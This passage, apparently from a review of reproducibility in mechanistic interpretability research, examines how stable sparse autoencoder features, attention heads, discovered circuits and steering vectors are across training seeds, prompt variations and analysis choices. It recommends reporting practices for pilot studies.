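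Results conflict on which type of SAE is most consistent across seeds. Song and colleagues got their highest scores from TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the most active features for each token. Paulo and Belrose found that the older design, which uses a penalty to discourage activity, shared more features between seeds than TopK did. Gerasimov and colleagues also found the older design more consistent. In their runs, 81% of its features were stable, compared with 52% in a TopK SAE with about as many active features, although the older design reconstructed the model's activity less accurately. The results may conflict because Song and colleagues' SAEs of the older design had many rarely active features, which pulled down the average score. Until someone resolves this, researchers running a pilot can't treat the type of SAE as evidence that a feature would return with a new seed.

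Reusing a seed can make features look more consistent than they are. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed. An earlier study had matched features between SAEs on neighbouring layers in that collection, and Paulo and Belrose think the result probably depended on the common seed.

### What the threshold does to the figure

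The usual threshold of 0.7 is a convention. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised it, the share of stable features fell and the share of unstable ones rose for every type of SAE they tested. The ranking of the types stayed the same, so it is more robust to the choice of threshold than any particular percentage is.

How much the percentage changes with the threshold depends on how the cosines are distributed. Paulo and Belrose found two clusters, one of close matches and one of poor ones. If a threshold falls between two such clusters, moving it slightly reclassifies few features. The threshold can matter much more when most of the matches are moderate. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) used the same matching method to compare SAEs trained on different amounts of data, so its results do not measure the effect of a seed. For one type of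 SAE on the language model Gemma-2-2B, the encoder and decoder matchings picked the same counterpart for 67% of features, but only 2.2% also had both cosines above 0.7. The average decoder cosine was 0.45.

Depending on the cosine threshold, a report could truthfully say that pair of SAEs agrees on 67% or 2.2% of their features. Giving the share at several thresholds, or a histogram of the cosines, would show readers how much the result depends on the threshold.

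The low cosines seem to reflect differences in meaning. Song and colleagues had a language model describe each feature in a matched pair and then rate the similarity of the two descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7. About 83% of all pairs were above 0.58.

### Which features tend to return

Features that are active more often usually reappear more reliably when an SAE is trained again with a new seed. In the TopK SAEs of Song and colleagues, the average cosine similarity between matched features rose from 0.51 for the least active group to 0.96 for the most active. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. However, Paulo and Belrose found a considerable number of unshared features that were active more often than the features shared by all their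 SAEs.

Stable and unstable features also tend to respond to different kinds of text. Gerasimov and colleagues generated short descriptions of each feature and kept the descriptions that predicted the feature's activity well. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable descriptions and 32% of the stable ones. Unstable features often respond to fragments of spelling, such as "Tro" at the start of a word. The feature for "the keys" in Moghadasi and Ghaderi responds to a whole word, and Gerasimov and colleagues found many whole-word features among the stable ones. The feature would therefore plausibly return in another SAE, but Moghadasi and Ghaderi had only one.

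A convincing description of a feature is weak evidence that the feature will reappear when an SAE is trained with a new seed. One feature in Paulo and Belrose responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted where it was active with a score of 0.87 out of 1, but the feature matched to it in the second SAE had a cosine similarity to it of 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words.

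To test whether unstable features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random sets of features and measured the damage to the SAE's reconstruction of the model's activity and to the model's next-token predictions. They switched off four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features are active less often. Switching off the unstable features still did much less damage on both measures.

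Unstable features may arise when two SAEs find the same region of the model's activity but divide it into features along different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions spanned by the unstable features of one SAE also captured most of the variation among the unstable features of another. Some overlap is to be expected, however, because the region's effective dimension was 59% to 65% of the full space, compared with about 80% for the stable features.

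Gerasimov and colleagues also showed that this mechanism can produce instability in an artificial dataset. They built 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space, 80 pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane, and trained SAEs on mixtures of them. The 80 general features returned in almost every run, but the 20 in the plane returned only about a quarter of the time. The researchers say this does not prove that every unstable feature in a language model arises the same way.

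In GPT-2, the share of unstable features fell as Gerasimov and colleagues trained their SAEs for longer, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Pooling several SAEs worked better. They collected the features from many seeds, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and trained the result briefly. The new SAE had fewer unstable features and reconstructed the activity almost as well as an ordinary one. On four standard SAE tests, it did slightly better on two and slightly worse on the other two. The method requires several SAEs, so a pilot that has enough compute for it could already report how often its feature returns.

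### Whether a matched feature has the same effect

Many pilots ablate a feature and report what happens to the output. Similar directions do not guarantee that ablating the matching feature in another SAE would have the same effect. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, with five SAE seeds in each of three settings. Li ablated a feature, separately ablated its match in another SAE, and compared the two changes in the model's output:

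error = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

Here δ is the change from ablating the original feature, δ′ is the change from ablating its match, and the sums run over the test images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, which means the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the original change.

| Setting | Matched pairs that pass, out of 2,560 | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Share of those pairs that pass |
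|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 512 | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, smaller SAE | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 | 89% |

No pair with a cosine of 0.7 or less passed, and no pair passed when Li shuffled the matches at random. Up to four in ten pairs above 0.7 also failed. A pilot may also need more than one successful match. In the three settings, 8%, 33% and 58% of the sampled features had a match that passed in all four other SAEs.

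A little algebra shows why a cosine of 0.7 is too lenient for this purpose. At the layer where the researcher makes the ablation, the equivalent error is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ measures how closely the two features agree on when and how strongly they are active, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Whatever the value of r, the error cannot be lower than 1 − (cρ)². To get it down to 0.25, cρ must be at least 0.87. If c is 0.7, the error is at least 0.51 even when the two features are active in exactly the same pattern. This calculation concerns the layer itself and not the final output, but Li found that it correctly predicted the result at the output for about 99% of pairs.

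Li also tried to reproduce each original feature with a weighted combination of all the features in the second SAE, which might be expected to work if the two SAEs merely divided the same region differently. In each setting, it worked for at most 11 of the pairs that did not have both cosines above 0.7. This does not directly contradict Gerasimov and colleagues, who studied language models and compared directions instead of effects, but it suggests that a shared region is of little help to someone who needs a particular ablation to replicate.

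The confidence intervals in Li, like those in many pilots, do not cover the uncertainty from retraining. For DINOv2 layer 6, the interval around 12% runs from 10% to 14%, but it comes from resampling the features while keeping the five trained SAEs fixed.

### Retraining the language model

With a retrained language model, researchers look for components that correspond, such as attention heads. Trott used nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and examined "1-back" heads, which attend to the token immediately before the current one. For a text of n tokens, the 1-back score of head h is

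R = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ A(i, i − 1)

where A(i, i − 1) is the share of attention that the head gives from token i to the token before it, and the sum runs from the second token to the last. Trott calculated this score on ten English stories at 16 points during training and followed the highest-scoring head in each model.

In all four sizes, strong 1-back attention consistently appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. Larger models developed it slightly earlier and reached higher scores. This shared timing is better evidence of consistency than the correlation between curves, which averaged 0.99 for different seeds of the same size. Any curves that start low and rise at about the same time will correlate, and the average was already 0.95 for models of different sizes.

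The location was less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest 1-back heads formed in layer 3 for some seeds and in layer 4 for others. A head's number within its layer can't be compared across seeds, because the architecture treats all heads in a layer the same way. The location results also changed when Trott divided the 1-back score by the attention a token gives to itself, while the timing results stayed the same.

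Trott proposes five ways in which a finding might carry over to another model, and the experiment tested only two of them.

| Axis | What would be the same in the other model | Result for 1-back heads across Pythia seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the component does | Not tested, since Trott measured attention but not its effect on the output |
| Developmental | When it forms during training | Strong agreement |
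| Positional | Where it is in the network | Limited agreement |
| Relational | How it interacts with other components | Not tested |
| Configurational | What geometric structure it has in the weights or activity | Not tested |

Trott considers the functional axis the minimum requirement for calling two components the same. Induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it, are the most promising example. Other researchers have found heads with this function in models of many sizes, where they form at similar times and work together with heads that attend to the previous token. Trott's own example, 1-back heads, is deliberately simple and meant as a lower bound on what the field should be able to generalize. Agreement on 1-back heads is little evidence about a 26-head circuit such as the one Wang and colleagues found for IOI.

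### When the method changes along with the seed

Researchers can also disagree about what a component does. According to *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) published contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in small networks trained to combine the elements of a mathematical group, a task with an exact right answer. Both explanations had passed peer review. Wu and colleagues (2025) later brought the two under one framework and concluded that each was partly right. Lan and colleagues attribute the conflict to the experimental methods, which made the two results impossible to compare directly.

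If that account is correct, more seeds alone would not have prevented the dispute. A team that applies one method to ten retrained networks makes the same choices each time, so its results can agree perfectly and still be incomplete. When two teams each train their own networks and use their own methods, a disagreement could come from the networks or the methods. Applying both methods to the same trained networks, then repeating the comparison on new seeds, can separate the two. A pilot team can make this possible with almost no extra work by releasing the weights of any network or SAE it trained.

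### Models that exist in only one copy

Trott acknowledges that most language models have no other seeds to test, and that the released models are not a representative sample, since companies and research groups built them for their own purposes. But Trott argues that a question can be important even if it is hard to study, and that researchers can at least use families such as Pythia and OLMo 2. Trott also notes that a single study doesn't have to test every axis. A study of location, for example, needs several seeds but not the checkpoints saved during training.

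This answers the objection that generalization is not worth studying, but it doesn't provide the missing evidence for a particular large model. Extrapolating from small models is risky because the trends go in different directions. In Trott's data, the timing of 1-back heads agreed more closely between larger models of different sizes than between smaller ones. In Paulo and Belrose, the overlap between SAE seeds was lowest for Llama 3 8B, the largest model they tested, although the SAEs for that model were also larger.

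A pilot whose claim covers only one model does not need other training seeds of that model, but the SAE's seed still matters. A researcher with access to the model's activations can train a second SAE even if nobody can train a second model. If the main feature appears again and ablating it has the same effect, two SAEs support the claim. If it does not appear, the researcher needs further evidence before describing the feature as part of the model.

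A report based on one training seed can therefore describe what happened in the tested model, including the effect of ablating a particular head. It can predict that a simple, useful type of head will also form in a retrained copy if it cites evidence from other seeds and labels the claim as a prediction. It should not predict the head's layer or number, or generalize from one successful seed to most seeds.

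For an SAE, the safe claim is that "this SAE contains a feature that is active on the word 'keys'". The stronger claim that "GPT-2 small has a feature for 'keys'" requires finding the feature in other SAEs too. To claim that ablating the feature changes the model's answers in a certain way, the researcher needs to repeat the ablation with the matching feature in each of those SAEs, since even a cosine similarity well above 0.7 between two features does not guarantee that ablating them has the same effect.

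## Experiments that change the prompts

Changing the prompts requires no retraining, so almost any pilot study can do it. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for circuit discovery, the search for the connections in a model that carry out a behaviour. An edge is a connection through which one component's output reaches another, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them.

Patching an edge alone gives its exact score, but this takes a separate run for every edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is a fast approximation. It multiplies the change in activity between the clean and corrupted prompts by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that activity. A refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several steps between the corrupted prompt and the clean one.

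### From scores to a circuit

An edge can matter a lot on one prompt and little on the next. Méloux and colleagues therefore treat its score as a random variable, which the researcher averages over n prompts:

s̄(e) = (1/n) × Σ s(e, xᵢ)

Here s(e, xᵢ) is the score of edge e on prompt xᵢ. The edges with the largest average scores form the circuit. When Méloux and colleagues computed exact scores in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was about half the mean. With EAP scores, it was larger than the mean.

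Averaging removes much of this variation. If the standard deviation is half the mean, 100 independent prompts give an average with a standard error of 5% of the mean. Selecting edges for a circuit is less reliable, because small differences decide which edges are included. Suppose the last place in a circuit should go to an edge with a true average of 0.50, and the next edge has 0.48. With independent errors, the weaker edge would have the higher measured average about 28% of the time with 100 prompts and 42% of the time with 12.

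### Three ways to change the prompts

Méloux and colleagues measured how much circuits change in practice. They studied GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version on three tasks: IOI, subject-verb agreement (SVA) and Greater-Than. In Greater-Than, the model has to complete a sentence such as "The plan lasted from the year 1142 to the year 11" with a later year.

Three experiments changed the prompts. The first was a bootstrap, which made 100 datasets by redrawing the original prompts with replacement. The second generated new datasets from the same source, and the third paraphrased the prompts. Each experiment then ran EAP-IG again and used the Jaccard index to compare the circuits' edges.

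| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| SVA | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| SVA | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
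| SVA | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Published average | | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |
| Average of the first five rows | | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The Jaccard index is lower than the share of edges that two circuits have in common, because it divides by the union of their edges. Two circuits of equal size share 72% of their edges when the index is 0.561 and 89% when it is 0.80.

The three published averages cover different experiments. The paraphrase average leaves out SVA because the team generated those sentences by grammatical rules rather than paraphrasing them. Over the five combinations that all three columns share, the bootstrap average falls to 0.43. The perfect score for GPT-2 small on SVA also means little, because the circuit found on the original data had a single edge, and two one-edge circuits can only score 0 or 1.

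Méloux and colleagues conclude from the low bootstrap figures that EAP-IG is very sensitive to the sample of prompts. The figures are odd, though. A bootstrap is supposed to imitate drawing a new sample from the same source, so the first two columns should be roughly similar.

The circuits' errors suggest that the two columns differ in more than the resampling. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. For the instruction-tuned Llama on IOI, it averaged 69% in the bootstrap runs and 22% with new datasets. It was also 69% on the original dataset before any resampling. The team took its original IOI dataset from one earlier paper and its generator from another, so the original prompts may have been harder for the method.

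On Greater-Than, the Jaccard index drops even though the errors in the two columns are similar, so the sensitivity to the sample is probably real. Its size is less certain than the averages suggest.

### Changing the settings on the same prompts

Méloux and colleagues also kept the prompts fixed and changed the scoring method, the way of combining scores, or the type of ablation. For the instruction-tuned Llama on Greater-Than, they compared seven combinations of settings. Six of the resulting circuits had an error of 19% or 20%, but their Jaccard index with the median circuit of the set ranged from 0.09 to 1.

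A researcher who tried only one of those settings could not have told from the error that another setting gives an almost entirely different circuit. Circuit size can also change. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, one setting gave a circuit of 7 edges with an error of 65%, and another gave one of 448 edges with an error of 59%.

As a further stress test, the team replaced the usual intervention with random noise added to the model's representation of the input words. In GPT-2 small, noise of amplitude 0.2 made the circuits vary a good deal while their average error stayed fairly low. They suggest this amplitude as a starting point for that model.

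### A tentative bar for stability

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely report the average Jaccard index over bootstrap resamples, together with the variation in circuit error. They tentatively suggest a threshold of 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

Only one of their own eight bootstrap results meets that threshold, and that circuit has just one edge. The threshold is also stricter for small circuits. Two 7-edge circuits that differ in one edge share 6 edges out of a union of 8, so their Jaccard index is 0.75. For two 20-edge circuits that differ in one edge, it is 0.90. A report that gives a Jaccard index should therefore also give the number of edges.

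A circuit can meet the threshold for stability and still describe the model poorly. For Llama-3.2-1B on SVA, the method found nearly the same circuit on each new dataset, with an index of 0.80, but the circuits disagreed with the full model on 77% of prompts.

The coefficient of variation, the recommended measure of variation in the error, divides the standard deviation by the mean, so it makes the error look less variable in circuits where it is large. In the bootstrap runs it was 0.24 for GPT-2 small on IOI, where the average error was 11%, and 0.04 for Llama-3.2-1B on SVA, where the average error was 80%. Reporting the mean error and its standard deviation separately avoids this problem.

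### Reducing the variation from resampling

Some of the instability comes from the scoring method and not from the model. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose a replacement for EAP-IG called conductance-based EAP, or CEAP. Both methods move from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in K small steps. If aₖ is an activity at step k and gₖ is the gradient there, the two scores are

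EAP-IG: (a_K − a₀) × (1/K) × Σ gₖ

CEAP: Σ gₖ × (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

EAP-IG weights every step equally, regardless of how much the activity changes during it. Suppose the activity rises from 0 to 0.5 in the first of two steps and from 0.5 to 3 in the second. The output rises by 2 for each unit of activity in the first step and does not respond in the second, so the activity changes the output by 2 × 0.5 = 1. CEAP gives 1, but EAP-IG gives 3 because it multiplies the total change in activity, 3, by the average gradient, 1.

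Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP ranks components correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches, and they construct a case in which EAP-IG ranks two such branches in the wrong order. Language models add up their components' outputs at each layer but also combine them in more complicated ways, so the proof covers only part of what a real model does.

To test CEAP, the team drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 for each task, found a circuit from each set and compared all six pairs. They did this separately for each template, on two sizes each of GPT-2 and Pythia. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as those of EAP-IG, and often more, so researchers who use CEAP in a pilot can expect a more repeatable circuit. However, CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful than those of EAP-IG.

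### Templates with different circuits

The comparison was run separately for each template because Wu and colleagues found that templates can matter more than the choice of prompts within them. For each task, they identified a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts written from different templates. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for subject-verb agreement (SVA) fell into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and hardly any between them. Prompt-to-prompt noise cannot easily explain this, since it would also have reduced the overlap within the groups.

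One pair of prompts shows the risk of assuming that a circuit found on one prompt will work on another. The first was "The senators like to watch television shows and", and the second was "The teachers the parent". Their circuits had 712 and 754 edges and shared only about 164. The team ran each prompt through the other's circuit and measured the probability of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one.

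| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like to watch television shows and" | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| "The teachers the parent" | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

The borrowed circuit kept most of the effect on the first prompt but favoured the wrong verb form on the second. The team chose this single pair as an illustration, so it shows that a reversal can happen but not how often.

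Circuits also depended on the template when traced with a different method. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a circuit from one run on one prompt, without a corrupted prompt or patching, by working backwards from the answer and looking for the signals that made each attention head attend where it did. The IOI circuits formed clear clusters by prompt format. In GPT-2 the clusters depended mainly on which name came first, and in Pythia on smaller changes of wording.

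When Franco and colleagues ran IOI in four languages, the models reused components across languages, but the signals between those components were often specific to one language. The circuits for two prompts can therefore look similar when listed by heads but different when listed by edges.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also found that the result depends on the unit of analysis. Across six tasks and five models, circuits of whole attention heads and larger blocks were highly consistent within a task, but ablating another task's circuit lowered accuracy about as much as ablating the task's own. Circuits of individual neurons were more specific to their tasks but much less consistent. High overlap between the circuits for two templates is therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism for the task, unless the researcher also checks that the circuits of unrelated tasks overlap less.

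The near-zero overlap in GPT-2 small is not typical of every task either. Wu and colleagues also studied small models trained on computer code, including some with most of their weights set to zero. They hoped these sparse models might use one circuit for all templates, but sparsity did not increase the overlap. On a task about closing quotation marks, circuits for different templates had an average Jaccard index of 0.37 in the ordinary model and 0.31 in the closest sparse model. On a second task, both models scored 0.39. At these values, the circuits for two templates share roughly half their edges, while choosing edges at random would give an index of about 0.03.

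### Do the two studies disagree about rephrasing?

In the experiments of Méloux and colleagues, paraphrasing the prompts had the highest average Jaccard index of the three changes, 0.799, and they describe the resulting circuits as relatively stable. That average does not support a description as strong as that of Wu and colleagues, who write that paraphrased prompts in those experiments "can yield dramatically different circuits". Taken at face value, the results of Méloux and colleagues show that rewording leaves about nine in ten edges in place, while Wu and colleagues found that it can replace nearly all of them.

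| | Méloux and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Each circuit comes from | A whole dataset, with scores averaged over prompts | A single prompt |
| What changes | Paraphrases of the prompts | Templates, often with a different grammatical structure |
| Tasks with varied wording | IOI and Greater-Than | Mainly SVA and IOI |
| Size of circuits | Mostly 7 to 26 edges on the original data | Often hundreds of edges, up to 6,000 |
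| Main result | Average Jaccard index of 0.799 | Two groups of SVA templates with almost no overlap |

Averaging alone could produce this difference. For example, a model might use ten edges for template A and ten other edges for template B. A researcher who averages over an equal mix of A and B and keeps the top 20 edges will find all 20. Another dataset with the same mix will give the same 20, so the two circuits will have a Jaccard index of 1. Circuits from a single A prompt and a single B prompt will have an index of 0. Both results are correct, but no single prompt uses the whole 20-edge circuit.

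The two teams also mean different things by rephrasing. In Wu and colleagues' templates for subject-verb agreement (SVA), one sentence may begin "The [noun] next to the [nouns]" and another "The [nouns] said the [noun]". Both involve subject-verb agreement, but they aren't paraphrases of each other. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the prompts for SVA, the task where the separation between templates was so sharp.

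Both teams varied the wording of the IOI prompts. The results of Franco and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two teams' findings. If GPT-2's circuit depends mainly on the order of the names, paraphrases that keep the order should leave it mostly intact, which would fit the index of 0.89 for GPT-2 small. This explanation is a guess that depends on whether the paraphrases kept the order.

So the measurements do not clearly conflict. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to apply one method to one set of templates, average the scores within each template, and compare the resulting circuits with those from mixed datasets.

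The teams still differ on what a circuit can be. Wu and colleagues argue that it may be impossible to find one comprehensive circuit for a task, because a task has countless possible templates. Their experiments support the narrower conclusion that a circuit averaged over several templates may not describe what the model does on any one of them. We don't yet know whether a few circuits could cover most ordinary ways of posing a task.

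They also suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. This would help researchers sort templates, but it would make "the model has one circuit for this task" true by definition. Researchers who use this definition in a pilot still have to report which human-defined task their prompts came from and how many of those prompts the circuit covers.

### When large errors on single prompts are harmless

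A circuit that works well on average can look terrible on individual prompts. Wu and colleagues argue that this variation is mostly harmless, and that it comes from how researchers compute faithfulness. They measure a circuit's failure as

U = |1 − Q(C)/Q(N)|

where Q(N) is the change in the full model's output between the corrupted and clean prompts, and Q(C) is the same change when only the circuit runs. A perfect circuit has U = 0. If the full model barely responds to the change of prompt, Q(N) is close to zero and U can become huge.

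Two invented prompts show the effect.

| Prompt | Q(N) | Q(C) | Gap | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 4.0 |

The circuit is closer to the full model on the second prompt, but its score there is 20 times worse. The same thing happened in GPT-2 small on SVA. The worst scores came from prompts with a Q(N) near zero, while the plain gap tended to be larger on prompts with a large Q(N). On one prompt, U rose from 0.27 with 31 edges to about 80 when the team added more edges, although it should have fallen as the circuit came to include more of the model.

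Division by a small number is only part of the explanation. Wu and colleagues found that when a prompt has a strong effect, the most important edges contribute much more than usual and the minor ones only slightly more. When the effect is weak, the contributions are spread over more edges, so a circuit of fixed size leaves out a larger share of the total contribution. The pattern held for GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on all three tasks.

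They fix this by adding up the effects before dividing. For the two invented prompts, the circuit's total is 0.45 and the full model's is 0.51, so U is 0.12, whereas averaging the two separate scores would give 2.1. However, adding first lets errors in opposite directions cancel. The circuit falls short by 0.10 on one prompt and overshoots by 0.04 on the other, so its total falls short by only 0.06. A pilot report can avoid both problems by printing Q(N) and Q(C) for every prompt next to the overall figure.

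The argument also does not apply when Q(N) is large and the circuit still misses most of it. In that case, the circuit has failed on that prompt. Nor does the argument apply to measures that don't involve such a division, such as the probability difference in the example of the senators and the teachers.

### Steering vectors

The effect of a steering vector also varies from prompt to prompt, and this variation is harder to dismiss. A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations to push it towards a behaviour such as honesty or refusal. The usual method, contrastive activation addition, uses pairs of texts in which one answer shows the behaviour and the other does not. The vector is the average difference in activations between the two, and a multiplier sets its strength.

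Early successes with steering vectors were mostly reported as averages. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that steering had the opposite of the intended effect on many individual inputs, and in many datasets on almost half of them. Prompt format was part of the cause, as the way a question presented the desired option explained much of the variation.

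Changing the type of prompt did not make steering reliable. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven worked on average and none was clearly best, but the effect varied widely between samples and was often the reverse of the intended one. Vectors built from different types of prompt for the same behaviour often pointed in different directions.

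*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis on the same problem, used Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets of two-choice questions. Steering moved between 29% and 43% of samples the wrong way, and the share in individual datasets ranged from 3% to 50%.

An average hides differences between prompts. If steering raises the logit difference by 2 on six prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other four, the mean effect is +0.8. Readers who see only the mean would conclude that the vector works, without learning that it has the opposite effect on 40% of the prompts.

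More recent work tries to predict when steering will succeed. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested six models on 38 datasets. They used half of each dataset to build the vector and the other half to measure how steeply the average logit difference rose with the multiplier. They compared this slope with a signal-to-noise ratio:

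SNR = ‖μ‖² / (V⁺ + V⁻)

Here μ is the steering vector, and V⁺ and V⁻ are the total variances of the activity within the positive and negative examples. The ratio is high when the two groups are far apart relative to the spread within each. Its correlation with the slope was 0.76 overall, and between 0.69 and 0.82 in individual models.

In artificial data with a known direction, the ratio was high when the vector was close to that direction. This could plausibly explain the correlation, but Bhattarai and Alhanai caution that they have not shown that better separation causes better steering.

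Researchers can compute the ratio from a pilot's training examples before steering, and a low value is a useful warning. But the study uses the ratio to predict the average response of a dataset, not the response of a single prompt. Even when the ratio is high, researchers still need to count how many prompts moved the wrong way.

### Reporting the prompts and the stability of the result

For a pilot, the most useful addition is usually a list of the templates and the number of prompts from each. The list should show how the templates differ, such as in the order of the names, the grammatical structure or the position of the desired option, because each of these changed the result in at least one of the studies above. The list also lets readers judge the effective sample size. If the researcher paraphrased the prompts, one example before and after rewording will show whether the paraphrases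 changed anything the model is likely to use.

Results for each prompt belong in an appendix or a data file, even when there are hundreds. The main text can give the mean, the spread, the results by template and the share of prompts on which the effect had the opposite sign. For a circuit, it should also state whether the researcher averaged over templates before selecting edges. If so, the researcher can run the finished circuit on each template separately. A large drop in performance on one template suggests that averaging merged several mechanisms.

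Researchers should list the prompts they excluded, explain why, and give the number excluded from each template. Prompts with a weak effect are especially tempting to drop because they produce the most extreme faithfulness scores. Researchers should also state the exclusion rule and whether they chose it before seeing the results, and report the main result with and without the excluded prompts.

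Missing runs should be reported too. Méloux and colleagues use three tasks and three models, but their detailed results cover eight of the nine combinations, with no entry for GPT-2 small on Greater-Than. If a search sometimes finds no circuit, an average over the successful runs will overstate the search's stability.

Researchers should also state whether a stability figure comes from redrawing single prompts or whole templates. With three templates, redrawing whole templates can produce only ten different mixes, however many resamples they run, and one resample in nine will contain a single template three times. Leaving out one template at a time and showing the three resulting circuits is more informative.

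A short disclosure can cover most of this, as in this invented example for a circuit study: "We used 120 prompts, ten from each of 12 templates. We excluded nine on which the model chose the wrong name, seven of them from template 4. Over 100 resamples of whole templates, the circuits had 18 to 25 edges and a mean Jaccard index of 0.62. Eleven edges appeared in at least 90 of the 100 circuits." The index of 0.62 is below the suggested threshold, but readers can rely on those eleven edges for prompts like these.

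## Experiments that vary the analysis or run it on a null case

After fixing the model and prompts, a researcher still has to choose a metric, a type of ablation, a threshold for including components and the layers to examine. Trying many combinations carries the same risk as searching through many heads. Two metrics, three types of ablation and four layers make 24 analyses. If these were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 71%. Analyses of the same data are correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but usually still above 5%. If a paper reports only the successful analysis, readers don't know that 23 others were run.

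A p-value can be invalid even when the researcher runs only one test, if the data influenced the choice of test. For example, a researcher who notices a large effect in layer 9 and tests only that layer might have tested layer 7 if the noise had been different. *ForkSCOPE* (2026), which maps the choices in collections of data analyses, describes this problem as the garden of forking paths.

### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

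In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed early on how much these choices matter. (Joseph Miller is not the Miller who wrote *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.) They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation procedure. Then they retested the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues without changing the circuit.

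The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported came from mean ablation of whole heads at particular token positions. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual edges instead, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit gave the right name a larger advantage over the wrong one than the full model did. Scores were lower when they replaced activity with its value on another prompt rather than with an average, and when they ablated at every token position rather than at particular ones. The score also depended on how many prompts were used to compute the average.

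Different ablation methods can test different things. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny model that computes the proportion of characters so far that are x's. They know its exact algorithm because the model was compiled from a program instead of trained. One edge carries information about token positions, which is the same for every text. Setting the edge's activity to zero destroys this information, but replacing that activity with the edge's activity on another text changes nothing. The edge therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under the replacement method.

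For IOI, zero ablation tests for a circuit that includes the decision to output a name, while mean ablation tests for a circuit given that decision. Readers cannot tell from "we ablated the remaining heads" alone which of the two was tested.

The choice of corrupted prompt has a similar effect on patching. In one IOI experiment in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), the corruption changed the indirect object and the first mention of the other name. Patching then detected the heads that copy names and the heads that work against them, but missed the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name.

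### Running every defensible analysis

A multiverse analysis runs every reasonable combination of choices and reports all the results. Steegen and colleagues introduced the idea in 2016 for choices in data processing, according to *IPMAN* (2026), a paper on visualizing these analyses. Each complete set of choices is called a specification. A related method, the specification curve, plots the estimates in order and marks which choices produced each one, according to *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026).

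Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, applied the method to circuit discovery. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation on how those systems work, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts using the same tool on the same model would file compatible statements.

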